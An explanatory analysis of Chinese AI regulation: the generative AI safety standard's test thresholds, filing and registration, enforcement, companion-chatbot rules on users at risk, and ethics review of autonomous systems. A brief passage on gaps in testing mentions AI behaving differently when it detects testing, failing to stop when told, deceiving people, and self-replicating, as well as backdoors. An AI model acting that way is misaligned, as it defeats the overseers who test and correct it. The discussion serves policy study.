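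The 90% mark also applies to the sample as a whole. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 from a risk with 50 questions. A model could fail every question on four such risks, including the promotion of terrorism and of ethnic hatred, and still pass if it answered everything else acceptably. The refusal test is tighter. In a bank of 500 with 20 questions on each risk, a sample of 300 would include about 12 on each, so a model could fail every question on one risk and stay within the allowance of 15, but not on two.

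Another weakness is that a company may train its model on its own test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require the final assessment to use new questions. A high score could then reflect familiarity with the questions. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem somewhat, and the provincial and national tests should reduce it further if officials use their own questions.

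### Where people must judge, and who signs

For a text-only chatbot, the manual checks in the table add up to 5,600 human judgements: 4,000 on training data, 1,000 on answers and 600 on refusals. At a minute each, these would take about 93 hours. The standard sets no minimum number of assessors and does not require them to be independent of the team that built the model.

Human review is more demanding during training. When workers label examples that teach the model to respond safely, at least one reviewer other than the labeller must approve each one. For examples that teach ordinary skills, checking a sample from each batch by hand is enough.

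The standard also requires staff to monitor the service after launch, and their number must suit its size. According to a note, their work includes keeping up with national policy and analysing complaints. They must use what they learn to improve the quality and safety of the output, but no one is required to read answers before users see them.

The rule on signatures comes from the standard's predecessor, a technical document of February 2024 that CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) translates. It let the provider assess itself or hire a third party. If the provider did the work itself, at least three responsible people had to sign the report:

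- the company's legal representative;
- the person in overall charge of the assessment, who had to be the company's main manager or its head of cybersecurity;
- the person in charge of checking legality, who had to be the main manager or the head of legal affairs.

A legal representative who also ran cybersecurity or legal affairs could sign in both capacities, with a note explaining this. In a small company, two people might therefore supply all three signatures.

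GB/T 45654-2025 does not repeat the 2024 signature rule, so a company filing now must ask its provincial CAC office who has to sign. The omission weakens accountability, because the 2024 rule tied named executives to a particular set of test results, while the only comparable role in the new standard is a person in charge of intellectual property.

The older document also gave companies more room to report shortfalls. It required a verdict on each provision, with evidence, and a company that missed a requirement could report that it had only "partially met" the requirements overall, provided it explained the shortfall and its plan to correct it. The 2025 standard allows only two results for each item, compliant or non-compliant.

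### What happens when the model changes

Suppose the Guangzhou company replaces its model six months after launch. The standard requires it to repeat its internal safety assessment after an "important" update and keep the results. It does not define "important", so the company must decide whether better mathematical ability or a longer memory qualifies. The standard also does not require the company to get official approval before releasing the new version.

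The company may also have to amend its filing, because Article 17 of the Interim Measures covers changes and cancellations. Such amendments appear to be rare. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 133 new filings in September and October 2026 but only one change to an existing filing, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list when that period began. Developers update their models often, so most updates evidently do not lead to a published amendment. A filing number therefore shows that a version of the service passed review, but not necessarily the version now in use.

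### Registration for applications built on a filed model

A company that uses another provider's filed model has an easier route, called registration. For example, a travel agency whose trip planner sends questions to a filed model through an API registers the planner with the local CAC office. The Guangzhou guide exempts such applications from the security assessment report but still requires test accounts and other documents.

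According to Sabio, whether an application can register or needs a full filing depends on control of the model. An application that only adds its own instructions to a filed model can usually register, and one that lets the model look up the company's documents often can too. Fine-tuning the model's weights or running an open-source model independently generally requires a full filing. An application that calls an unfiled foreign model generally cannot register, which steers Chinese app makers towards models that the CAC has already reviewed.

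Both lists have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) lists 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives totals of 988 and 598 for 30 June 2026. By 31 October, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications.

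| Period | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |

Registrations overtook filings in 2026, so more companies are relying on another company's assessment. This avoids repeated testing of the same model, but those tests cover little of what an application adds to it. A model that passed its assessment as a general chatbot may behave differently when a tutoring app instructs it to play a character or gives it new documents to draw on. The application's provider remains responsible for its service, even though it submits no assessment report.

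Services already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users can then see which model an app uses, but they can't use the number to look up test results.

### Enforcement against providers and against users

App stores were enforcing the rules on generative AI before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

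The largest recent effort is the CAC's 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI. Its results up to early September, in People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), combine measures against very different targets:

| Target | Reported action |
|---|---|
| Content | More than 5.61 million items removed |
| Users' accounts | Action against more than 49,000 |
| Websites and apps | Action against more than 2,400 |

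Only the last row covers services, and its figure is about a twentieth of the figure for accounts. Many of the account holders had misused AI tools, for example by swapping faces and voices to impersonate public figures. The penalized services included platforms that hosted AI agents with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue. The published figures do not separate services that lacked a filing from those that broke content rules, so they do not show how strictly the CAC enforces the filing requirement.

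The campaign also led large companies to change their practices, though no fines against them were reported. According to the CAC, the providers of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo vetted developers more strictly for their app stores and rechecked apps already listed.

Individual managers can face criminal charges. Yin and colleagues report that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI chat service, is being prosecuted for pornographic content that the AI generated. They also warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal output. If those are the regulator's priorities, a small unfiled service that attracts no complaints may stay online for some time.

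### Whether filing works as a licence

Filing is not formally a licence, and China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow a ministry to create a new licence through its own rules. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to a security assessment and algorithm filing but not to a separate filing for generative AI, and it does not expressly prohibit a launch before the paperwork is complete. Article 23 covers permits separately and requires them only where a statute or State Council regulation does.

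Chinese scholars disagree about the legal character of filing, even in the milder form that applies to algorithms. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that algorithm filing should count as an "administrative fact", roughly an act of record-keeping that does not itself grant or withhold a right. Liu attributes some of the difficulty in implementing the system to this uncertainty.

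Officials test a chatbot before its release, can demand changes to the model, and withhold the filing number until they are satisfied. Guangzhou's guide calls the procedure a "launch" filing and uses the ordinary Chinese word for approval to describe the provincial decision.

Apple's case shows how registration affects a commercial launch. In July 2026 the CAC listed Apple Intelligence, the company's package of AI features, for use on iPhones in China. Sellers, citing Reuters, wrote that this cleared the way for a long-awaited launch (*Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*, 2026). Tate treated the listing as permission (*Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026), and Apple's Tim Cook apparently did too, judging by the headline of a China Daily article (*Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, 2026). In November, AppleInsider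 reported a further registration for iPads and Macs (*Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China*, 2026), which suggests that the iPhone listing did not cover them.

In practice, filing works as a licence for a public chatbot of any size, but the difference in legal form still matters to the applicant. A formal licence would come with statutory time limits and a right to written reasons for a refusal, while a company waiting for a filing number has no published national deadline. This informality lets the CAC adjust its demands as models change, but also makes its decisions harder to predict or challenge.

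The procedure is also weaker than a licence because chatbot providers mostly decide for themselves whether a new model needs another assessment. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, usually has to return to the regulator when it changes a certified design.

### Risks outside the question bank

The procedure can detect only the risks it tests for. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes the 2024 draft of the standard as focused mainly on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech and defamation as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Regulators elsewhere also try to prevent many of these harms. But the standard does focus on content, since nearly every risk on the final list is a property of a piece of text, image or sound.

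A test of this kind measures a model's answers to questions, not its actions when it has access to a payment account or a company's servers. None of the six checks in the table gives the model a tool to use, so an agent could pass them all and then delete the wrong files. The checks also do not test whether a system stops when a person tells it to, or whether it behaves the same way when it detects that it is being tested.

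The standard also does not weight failures by severity. An insulting remark about someone's home region and usable instructions for a weapon each count as one failure out of 1,000. Its list of risks has no separate entry for help with biological or chemical weapons, or for malware. An assessor could classify such answers as content that endangers national security or that the law prohibits, but the standard does not require test questions on these subjects or set a lower permitted failure rate for them.

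The 2024 document told providers to watch for long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this warning. The 2025 standard, which providers now use for their assessments, omits the warning and does not mention deception or self-replication. The omission may have a technical explanation, such as a wish to keep only requirements that an assessor can check.

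Some of the standard's requirements go beyond content. Providers must inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), monitor inputs for attacks and audit their code for vulnerabilities. For uses such as automatic control or medical information, they need protections suited to the risk. Assessors check most of these items by reading the provider's plans and records, so a provider can comply by having a procedure and evidence of using it, without having to meet a pass rate.

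Jia Kai (2024), in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, considered the 2024 document an important first step because no national body in China had previously set out what an algorithm safety assessment should examine. He noted that it was not mandatory and that its effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. The same is true of its successor. The CAC could add questions about weapons or tests of tool use to its own technical review without changing the standard, but a provider reading the published requirements would not know to prepare for them.

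## Companion chatbots: when a provider must step in for a user at risk

Testing a chatbot's answers one at a time shows little about its effect on a lonely person who talks to it every night for a year. The CAC and four other agencies addressed this use in the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, issued on 10 April 2026 and in effect from 15 July. The Measures add to the generative AI rules, including filing, and require the provider to watch for danger to the user as well as illegal output. Article numbers follow the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) and, for penalties, the complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*.

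Regulators had cases in China and abroad in mind. Singer and Sheehan (2026) report in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that Chinese policy discussions often cite the case of a Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI, a role-play chatbot company, after his suicide. In June 2025, Chinese media reported that a similar app, Zhumengdao, had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

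### Which chatbots count as companions

Article 2 covers AI services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer the public in mainland China "continuous emotional interaction". It excludes customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve such interaction. It therefore covers a virtual girlfriend but not a bank's help bot. A homework assistant that a student confides in every evening could fall on either side, because the exclusion depends on the interaction, not the product's label.

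The December 2025 draft did not include the word "continuous" or the list of exclusions. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that it could have covered nearly every public chatbot, since most will discuss feelings if asked. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the final text, unlike the generative AI rules, does not mention foreign providers and probably does not apply to them.

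The largest companies responded by withdrawing from the regulated category. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down user-made personas around 15 July, and that Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Some users lost characters modelled on dead relatives. The Measures do not ban such characters for adults, so the companies went further than required. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, and smaller apps kept running.

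### Dependence, reminders and minors

Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 prohibits excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming their real relationships. In both translations, these three acts read as parts of one offence, so a regulator might have to show all three. Just Security reads Article 8 more broadly, treating damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence. The Measures set no test for when attachment becomes dependence.

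The duties in Articles 18 and 19 are easier to check. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up, when a user shows signs of overdependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user to watch the time. The draft required a reminder to take a break instead, but neither version requires the app to close. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation.

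Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode, in which guardians can receive risk alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending. Providers must also give users wrongly classified as minors a way to appeal.

Much depends on whether the app knows the user's age. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification. It also found that children can register with an adult's identity or phone number. In minor mode, Maoxiang offers just four characters: three teachers or tutors and a homework helper.

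### From human takeover to "necessary" intervention

The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025 required a provider to have a human take over the conversation ("由人工接管对话") when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The provider also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Article 13 of the final text no longer requires a person to take over the conversation, but the provider must still alert the user's contact. When a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding assistance". An employee may still join the conversation, but an automated reply with a helpline number appears to be enough if the provider also alerts the contact.

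| Point | December 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat of suicide or self-harm | Human takeover, plus notice to a guardian or emergency contact | "Necessary" intervention, plus the same notice |
| Contact details at registration | Required for minors and elderly users | Required from users generally, as "necessary information" |
| Serious financial loss | Soothing message and a route to professional help | Intervention and notice to the contact |
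| Security assessment | Must cover human takeovers | Must cover "intervention management" |
| User in serious danger | Restrict or end that user's service, keep records, report to authorities | No equivalent; a similar duty covers serious risks in the service itself, without the report |

The drafters seem to have removed the takeover deliberately, since they also deleted it from the list of things a provider must cover in its security assessment. The CAC does not appear to have explained why. Geopolitechs groups the deletion with other relaxed operational requirements and interprets it as a pragmatic choice to keep the aim while giving companies flexibility in how they meet it.

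Critics of the draft had already given two possible reasons. Singer and Sheehan called the takeover "logistically complicated", and they cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger's sudden arrival in a conversation the user thought private could make matters worse. A large company could meet the logistical objection, which is about cost, by hiring. Daum's objection would apply even to a well-staffed service, although it depends on how the person enters and whether the user knew beforehand that this could happen.

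### One late-night conversation

Suppose a 24-year-old man opens a companion app at 11 p.m. He named his mother as his emergency contact when he registered. At 1 a.m. the app reminds him how long he has been online. He writes that everything is hopeless. Twenty minutes later, he writes that he intends to kill himself.

Article 13 requires the provider to identify danger to a user promptly while protecting the user's privacy. It does not specify whether software or a person should do this, or how often the method may fail. A classifier can miss a threat made indirectly or in dialect. It can also mistake a song lyric, a role-play scene or a memory of an earlier crisis for a current crisis.

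Even a good classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations in a night and 100 involve a genuine threat. Software that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would raise about 1,095 alarms, of which about 1,000 would be false. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but miss more people in danger.

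When a user writes that everything is hopeless, the provider must generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. This reply can do harm if the software misjudges the user. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes helpline prompts that interrupted autobiographical conversations and made the user more distressed. This single complaint shows that such harm can happen, but it isn't enough to estimate how often.

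The user's explicit statement triggers the duty to intervene. The app could give him a helpline number, drop the character's persona or connect him to a trained employee. The Measures do not rank these options. If he asks to leave, Article 19 requires the app to stop promptly, so the provider can't hold him in conversation until help arrives, but it must still contact his mother.

A person could review a conversation without taking it over, which would be less intrusive. Just Security reports that at OpenAI both automated systems and trained reviewers may trigger notices to linked parents in cases of acute distress. A reviewer who checks the conversation before anyone calls a parent could catch many of the false alarms without speaking to the user. But the reviewer would still be reading what the user believed he was telling only a machine. Huanqiu's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* reports a survey by Tencent's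 research institute of 2,903 Chinese internet users aged 18 to 40, in which 56.0% said they would tell an AI thoughts that were hard to share with people, and 14.4% said they would tell a person. Some of those willing to confide in an AI might stop if they expected an employee to read the conversation.

The provider must contact the mother "promptly", with no limit in minutes. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Han Kun, describes this contact as something to do "when necessary", but Article 13 contains no such qualification. She may be asleep at half past one, or her number may be out of date, but the Measures do not require a second contact or a call to the emergency services. They also make no exception for a contact who is part of the problem, such as a violent parent or partner.

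It is also unclear how much the provider may tell the user's mother. Article 16 forbids giving users' interaction data to third parties unless a law provides otherwise or the user has expressly agreed. The Personal Information Protection Law allows the use of personal information when necessary to protect someone's life in an emergency, which should cover a short warning. Sending her the transcript would be harder to justify. A cautious provider would obtain the user's agreement at registration and limit the message to the danger and how to reach him. If the alarm is false, even that message tells her something he may not have wanted her to know.

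Suppose the mother later wants to know when the software detected the threat, what it replied and when the provider tried to call her. No article requires the provider to record these events for each user. Article 10 requires network logs "in accordance with law", and Article 24 requires records when the provider finds a serious risk in the service as a whole. The man can also delete his chat history under Article 16. The draft required providers to keep records about a user in serious danger, which would have given her more of this information.

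The Measures do not give her a right to compensation either. The penalties in Article 30 follow the 2022 Provisions, ranging from a warning to a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but regulators can also suspend new registrations and, in serious cases, order the provider to stop the service. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. The draft had no fines of its own. The new maximum, about US$30,000, is still small for a large platform.

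### Unclear terms and unclear parties

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University make the most detailed criticism of the final text in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), published in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal. They argue that "emotional interaction" is too abstract to define which chatbots the rules cover. If regulators read it broadly, providers of ordinary functional chatbots would face heavy duties, and officials would have less time for the dangerous ones.

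Dong and Wang propose four signs of a companion service:

- it interacts with the same user over many exchanges;
- it adapts to that user's history and preferences;
- its replies go beyond a task to comfort or maintain a relationship;
- its main purpose is something like a human relationship.

A service would not need to show all four. They would add a list of typical products, including virtual companions and non-medical emotional support, and a longer list of exclusions.

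The final text already meets part of this criticism, because it excludes the customer service and educational tools that worry the critics. 段 and colleagues, writing before the article appeared, also treated continuity as the dividing line, so that the rules would cover long-term companionship but not a single customer-service chat. That does not settle the case of a homework assistant that gradually becomes a confidant, though a technical standard might. By February 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee had invited submissions for one to accompany the rules. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, that would count an exchange as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises emotions, the result affects its output, and it replies in a structured empathetic style.

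Dong and Wang's second criticism is that the rules leave unclear who is responsible. The draft defined a provider only as an organisation or individual that uses AI to provide these services, and the final text deleted that definition. Suppose a start-up runs a companion app on another company's model. The start-up knows the user's age and his mother's phone number, while the developer may not know that anyone is using the model for companionship. Yet Article 11's duties on pre-training data seem to fall on the developer.

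They propose separating direct from indirect providers. The start-up would handle users and emergencies. The developer would be responsible for training data, basic safety and misuse of its interface, with more responsibility if it knew, or should have known, about a dangerous use. This matches duties to what each company can see and control. The hard cases would depend on what a developer "should have known" from the traffic through its interface, and finding out may mean monitoring more private conversations.

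They also object that the special protections depend on age alone. An adult with a serious mental illness gets the same emergency response under Article 13 as anyone else, but no extra protection before a crisis. They want providers to assess users' vulnerability before giving them access to highly immersive features, repeat the assessment when their behaviour changes, and let them appeal the result to a human reviewer.

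Dong and Wang recognise that this involves sensitive health information and would forbid its use for pricing or commercial profiling. They are less consistent on access. They say an emergency contact should not be a gatekeeper, but their suggested clause would require the contact's consent before a user with a mental health problem could use an emotional companion. This would give users who fear a refusal a reason to hide their condition. Officials do not appear to have published a reply to the article.

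### When a provider must assess and file

Article 22 requires a security assessment, with a report to the provincial CAC office, in any of these situations:

- the provider launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing one;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- it presents risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
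- the CAC or another competent department prescribes a further case, or a CAC office at provincial level or above demands an assessment.

The provider of a small app must therefore assess it at launch and again if it reaches the user thresholds. The report must cover training data, protection of minors and the elderly, complaints, how long people use the service, and how the provider identifies and handles users in extreme situations. Just Security notes that the report need not cover dependence as a separate item. The Measures also set no maximum rate for missed emergencies or false alarms.

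Latham & Watkins advise completing the assessment before launch. Article 22 does not expressly require the provider to wait for approval, but Article 25 requires app stores to check the assessment and filing status of companion apps and to refuse or remove those that break the rules. Provincial offices review the reports in writing each year. They can order a provider that skipped an assessment to do one, and may inspect its premises.

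Article 26 also requires algorithm filing under the 2022 Provisions, and the CAC must check the filed material annually. The 2022 Provisions do not require this yearly check for ordinary algorithm filings. Officials can therefore ask each year whether a companion app still has the emergency procedure described in its assessment, although the Measures do not require them to test it with a simulated crisis.

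## Ethics committees: approval before highly autonomous systems are developed

The rules on algorithms, chatbots and companion apps apply to services offered to the public. Ethics review starts earlier, when a team proposes to build something, and also covers work that may never reach the public.

Two sets of rules govern this review. In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general measures for all fields of research (the 2023 Measures), which took effect on 1 December. AI-specific measures (the 2026 Measures) followed in spring 2026, and the 2023 Measures still apply to whatever they do not cover. Article numbers follow the translations in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

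### The 2023 Measures and the second review

Organisations that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves "sensitive S&T ethics areas", a term the 2023 Measures do not define (Article 4). An organisation whose committee is not capable of the work must commission another committee in writing (Article 13).

A committee needs at least seven members. They must include specialists in the relevant science, in ethics and in law, members of different genders, and people from outside the organisation. Article 7 sets no minimum share of outsiders, so a committee made up mostly of employees appears to comply. The organisation supplies the staff, offices and money, and must ensure that the committee works independently.

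Ethics committees review research on people or laboratory animals, and other work that may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. For AI projects, they examine whether the system's design and use are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

Some projects then need a second review by outside experts. The 2023 list has seven entries, four of them biological or medical. The other three cover the development of:

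- "human-computer fusion systems" that strongly affect people's "subjective behavior, psychological or emotional states, or health";
- "algorithmic models, applications, and systems" that can "mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness";
- "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy", for use in "scenarios involving safety or personal health risks".

The last entry applies only when a system is highly autonomous and its setting is dangerous. It therefore excludes software that sets cinema ticket prices unaided, which endangers nobody, and may exclude a program that suggests a diagnosis to a surgeon, which may have little autonomy. Neither set of measures defines "high" autonomy, for example by whether a person must confirm each decision. Under Article 5, the organisation's own committee determines whether a project is on the list, and therefore whether outside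 experts review it.

For a listed project, the provincial or sector authority convenes a panel of at least five senior specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Committee members may not sit on a panel that reviews their own committee's decision. The panel checks whether the committee assessed the risks adequately, and can question the committee and the researchers. It then approves or rejects the project by a two-thirds vote of all its members. Formally, the committee makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion, but a rejection is in effect a veto because Article 47 makes it a violation to carry out a listed project that has not passed the second review.

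### What the 2026 Measures add

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of the AI rules in August 2025, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Ten departments issued the final text, dated 20 March 2026. The ministry announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The rules took effect when issued, though they are labelled a trial. They keep the three AI entries on the list almost unchanged.

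Article 15 requires committees to review six matters: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. To assess controllability, a committee must ask whether the system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.

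To judge whether responsibility is traceable, the committee looks mostly at records. It checks whether logs and similar measures record enough about the data, algorithms, models and systems at each stage to trace the whole chain, and whether the technical staff are qualified. These records cover more than the network logs the Cybersecurity Law requires. They would help an investigator reconstruct a failure, but Article 15 does not require the developer to name the person responsible for a particular decision.

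These questions have no pass marks, unlike the pre-release tests for chatbots, which set percentages. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint about science ethics in general in November 2026, at the founding of a national society for the field. Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026) reports her view that ethical positions are hard to carry out because they have principles but lack concrete measures.

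Non-binding guidance does little to fill that gap. On 19 May 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-005, whose nine principles include leaving control with humans. The document asks developers to maintain traceability and service providers to set up emergency intervention, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) says that it creates no new rules.

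The time limits in the 2026 Measures are more definite:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Committee's decision | 30 days from acceptance; longer in complex cases |
| Applicant's appeal | 3 working days |
| New decision after a well-founded appeal | 7 working days |
| Second review by experts | 30 days |
| Emergency review | Generally 72 hours; for listed projects, 36 hours for the stage before the experts |
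| Follow-up review | Generally at least every 12 months; every 6 for listed projects |

Article 32 sets no fine of its own and refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. The 2023 Measures do list violations, including starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and forging documents. Committee members are also liable for neglecting their duties or helping to falsify an application. Under Article 49, the organisation investigates first, but a higher authority steps in when the suspect is the organisation or its head.

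Under Article 26, a project may skip the expert panel if it is subject to registration, filing or approval under regimes such as those for synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, provided that regime also checks ethical compliance. The industry ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exception probably removes many public chatbots from the second review and leaves their scrutiny to the CAC, whose published tests deal mainly with content.

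According to Geopolitechs, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the 37 articles it translates contains that requirement.

### A hospital triage system

Suppose a hospital wants to develop triage software for its emergency department. The software would use each new patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to assign a level of urgency, then send the patient to a treatment room or the waiting area without consulting a nurse. An error could leave someone having a heart attack in the waiting area for two hours. The EU AI Act also classes emergency triage as a high-risk use.

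The project leader applies to the hospital's committee with a plan covering the algorithm, data sources, test methods and intended patients. The application also needs a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed commitment to research ethics. Two members can decide under a simplified procedure, but only for projects no riskier than daily life, so it would not be available here. At least five members must meet, and their backgrounds must include AI, its applications, ethics and law. If exactly five attend, four must vote in favour.

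The 2026 Measures do not spell out technical conditions for triage, but their criteria would support demands that the hospital:

- test the software on patients whose symptoms are easy to misread, and with a faulty monitor or missing data;
- let nurses change the urgency level or take a patient out of the automated queue;
- log the inputs, the model version, the result and any change by a nurse;
- show that staff can take over if the software fails on a crowded night.

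A trial on real patients would also fall under the 2023 rules on human research participants, which require informed consent and reasonable plans to treat or compensate injuries. Because an unconscious patient can't consent, the committee could insist that the software first run on old cases, or run silently while a nurse makes the decision.

The committee can approve the project, refuse it with reasons, or require "re-review after modification" (修改后再审). Geopolitechs' translation has "approval after modification" for the last option, but the Chinese text and the ministry's explanation both say "re-review". A hospital told to add an override button, for example, has to show the committee the revised plan before starting work.

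Because the software acts alone in a setting where people can die, the project should go to the expert panel. The hospital might try to avoid this by having a nurse confirm every result. If the nurse has time to examine the patient, the software is arguably no longer highly autonomous. With forty people waiting, the nurse could end up just clicking to confirm, and the committee would have to decide whether that still counts as human control. In June 2026 the cybersecurity standards committee consulted on draft guidelines for AI in healthcare that keep physicians as the decision-makers, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The draft supports requiring real confirmation but doesn't define what that is.

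The two reviews could take about 60 days. In an epidemic, the hospital could request the emergency procedure, but the 2023 Measures forbid using an emergency to justify a lower standard and require specialists in the relevant field to take part.

After approval, the committee should review the project at least every six months. If the hospital extends the software to children and the risks change significantly, the project needs a new review and expert opinion. The committee can suspend or end the project, but it is not present when emergency staff use the software, so whether a nurse can overrule the software depends on the controls the committee required beforehand.

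A second hospital that bought the finished software might not need to apply, since the 2026 Measures are aimed at research and development. If a patient is harmed, the 2023 Measures provide only for civil liability "according to law", so compensation again depends on other statutes.

### Who sits on the committees, and who pays them

This system is most firmly established in hospitals. Organisations must register their committees on a national platform within 30 days of setting them up, but no national total appears to be public. The best available evidence is a survey by Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026), *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, which collected answers between May and July 2024 from 313 institutions that had run state-funded projects in biomedicine and population health.

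| Type of institution | Surveyed | With an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Universities | 99 | 86 | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 17 | 13 |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee of the required size, but 67 reported some mechanism for monitoring ethical risks. This suggests that many companies monitor these risks without a body that can refuse a project. Xia and colleagues also found that committees had too few members with backgrounds in ethics, law or sociology, and some institutions told them that review standards were inconsistent and procedures opaque.

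The survey predates the 2026 Measures, and its sample comes from biomedicine, where ethics review is long established, so it can't provide a rate for AI companies. It also doesn't show how often committees reject projects, which would be a better test of their independence than the number of committees.

The case against in-house committees is that their members depend on the institution for money and careers. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* argues that the independence of a medical institution's internal committee is hard to guarantee because its daily work depends on that institution. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees*, a literature review, bases a committee's legitimacy on its structural independence from the institutions whose research it reviews. A committee of employees does not meet that standard, even if every member is conscientious. An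 engineer who votes to stop the company's main product may have to work with its managers the next day.

Outsiders, by contrast, may not understand what they are reviewing. In Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026), Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says that the ability of Chinese committees varies widely and that those without the relevant specialists should at least hire independent advisers. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* found a similar problem among health research committees in Tanzania, where staff described training that covered clinical trials but offered little on AI. Even a formally independent committee has to rely on the developer's account of a model's test results if it cannot interpret them itself.

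Using insiders for the first review and outsiders for the second is a reasonable answer to both problems, provided dangerous projects reach the second stage. The weak point is that the internal committee decides which projects fall on the list, and the organisation registers only those projects individually. If the hospital's committee wrongly classed the triage software as an aid to nurses, the project would not have its own entry on the national platform. Regulators might learn of it from the committee's annual report or from a complaint. Letting the provincial authority rule on borderline cases, or inspect a sample of unlisted projects, would address this more directly than adding another outsider to each committee.

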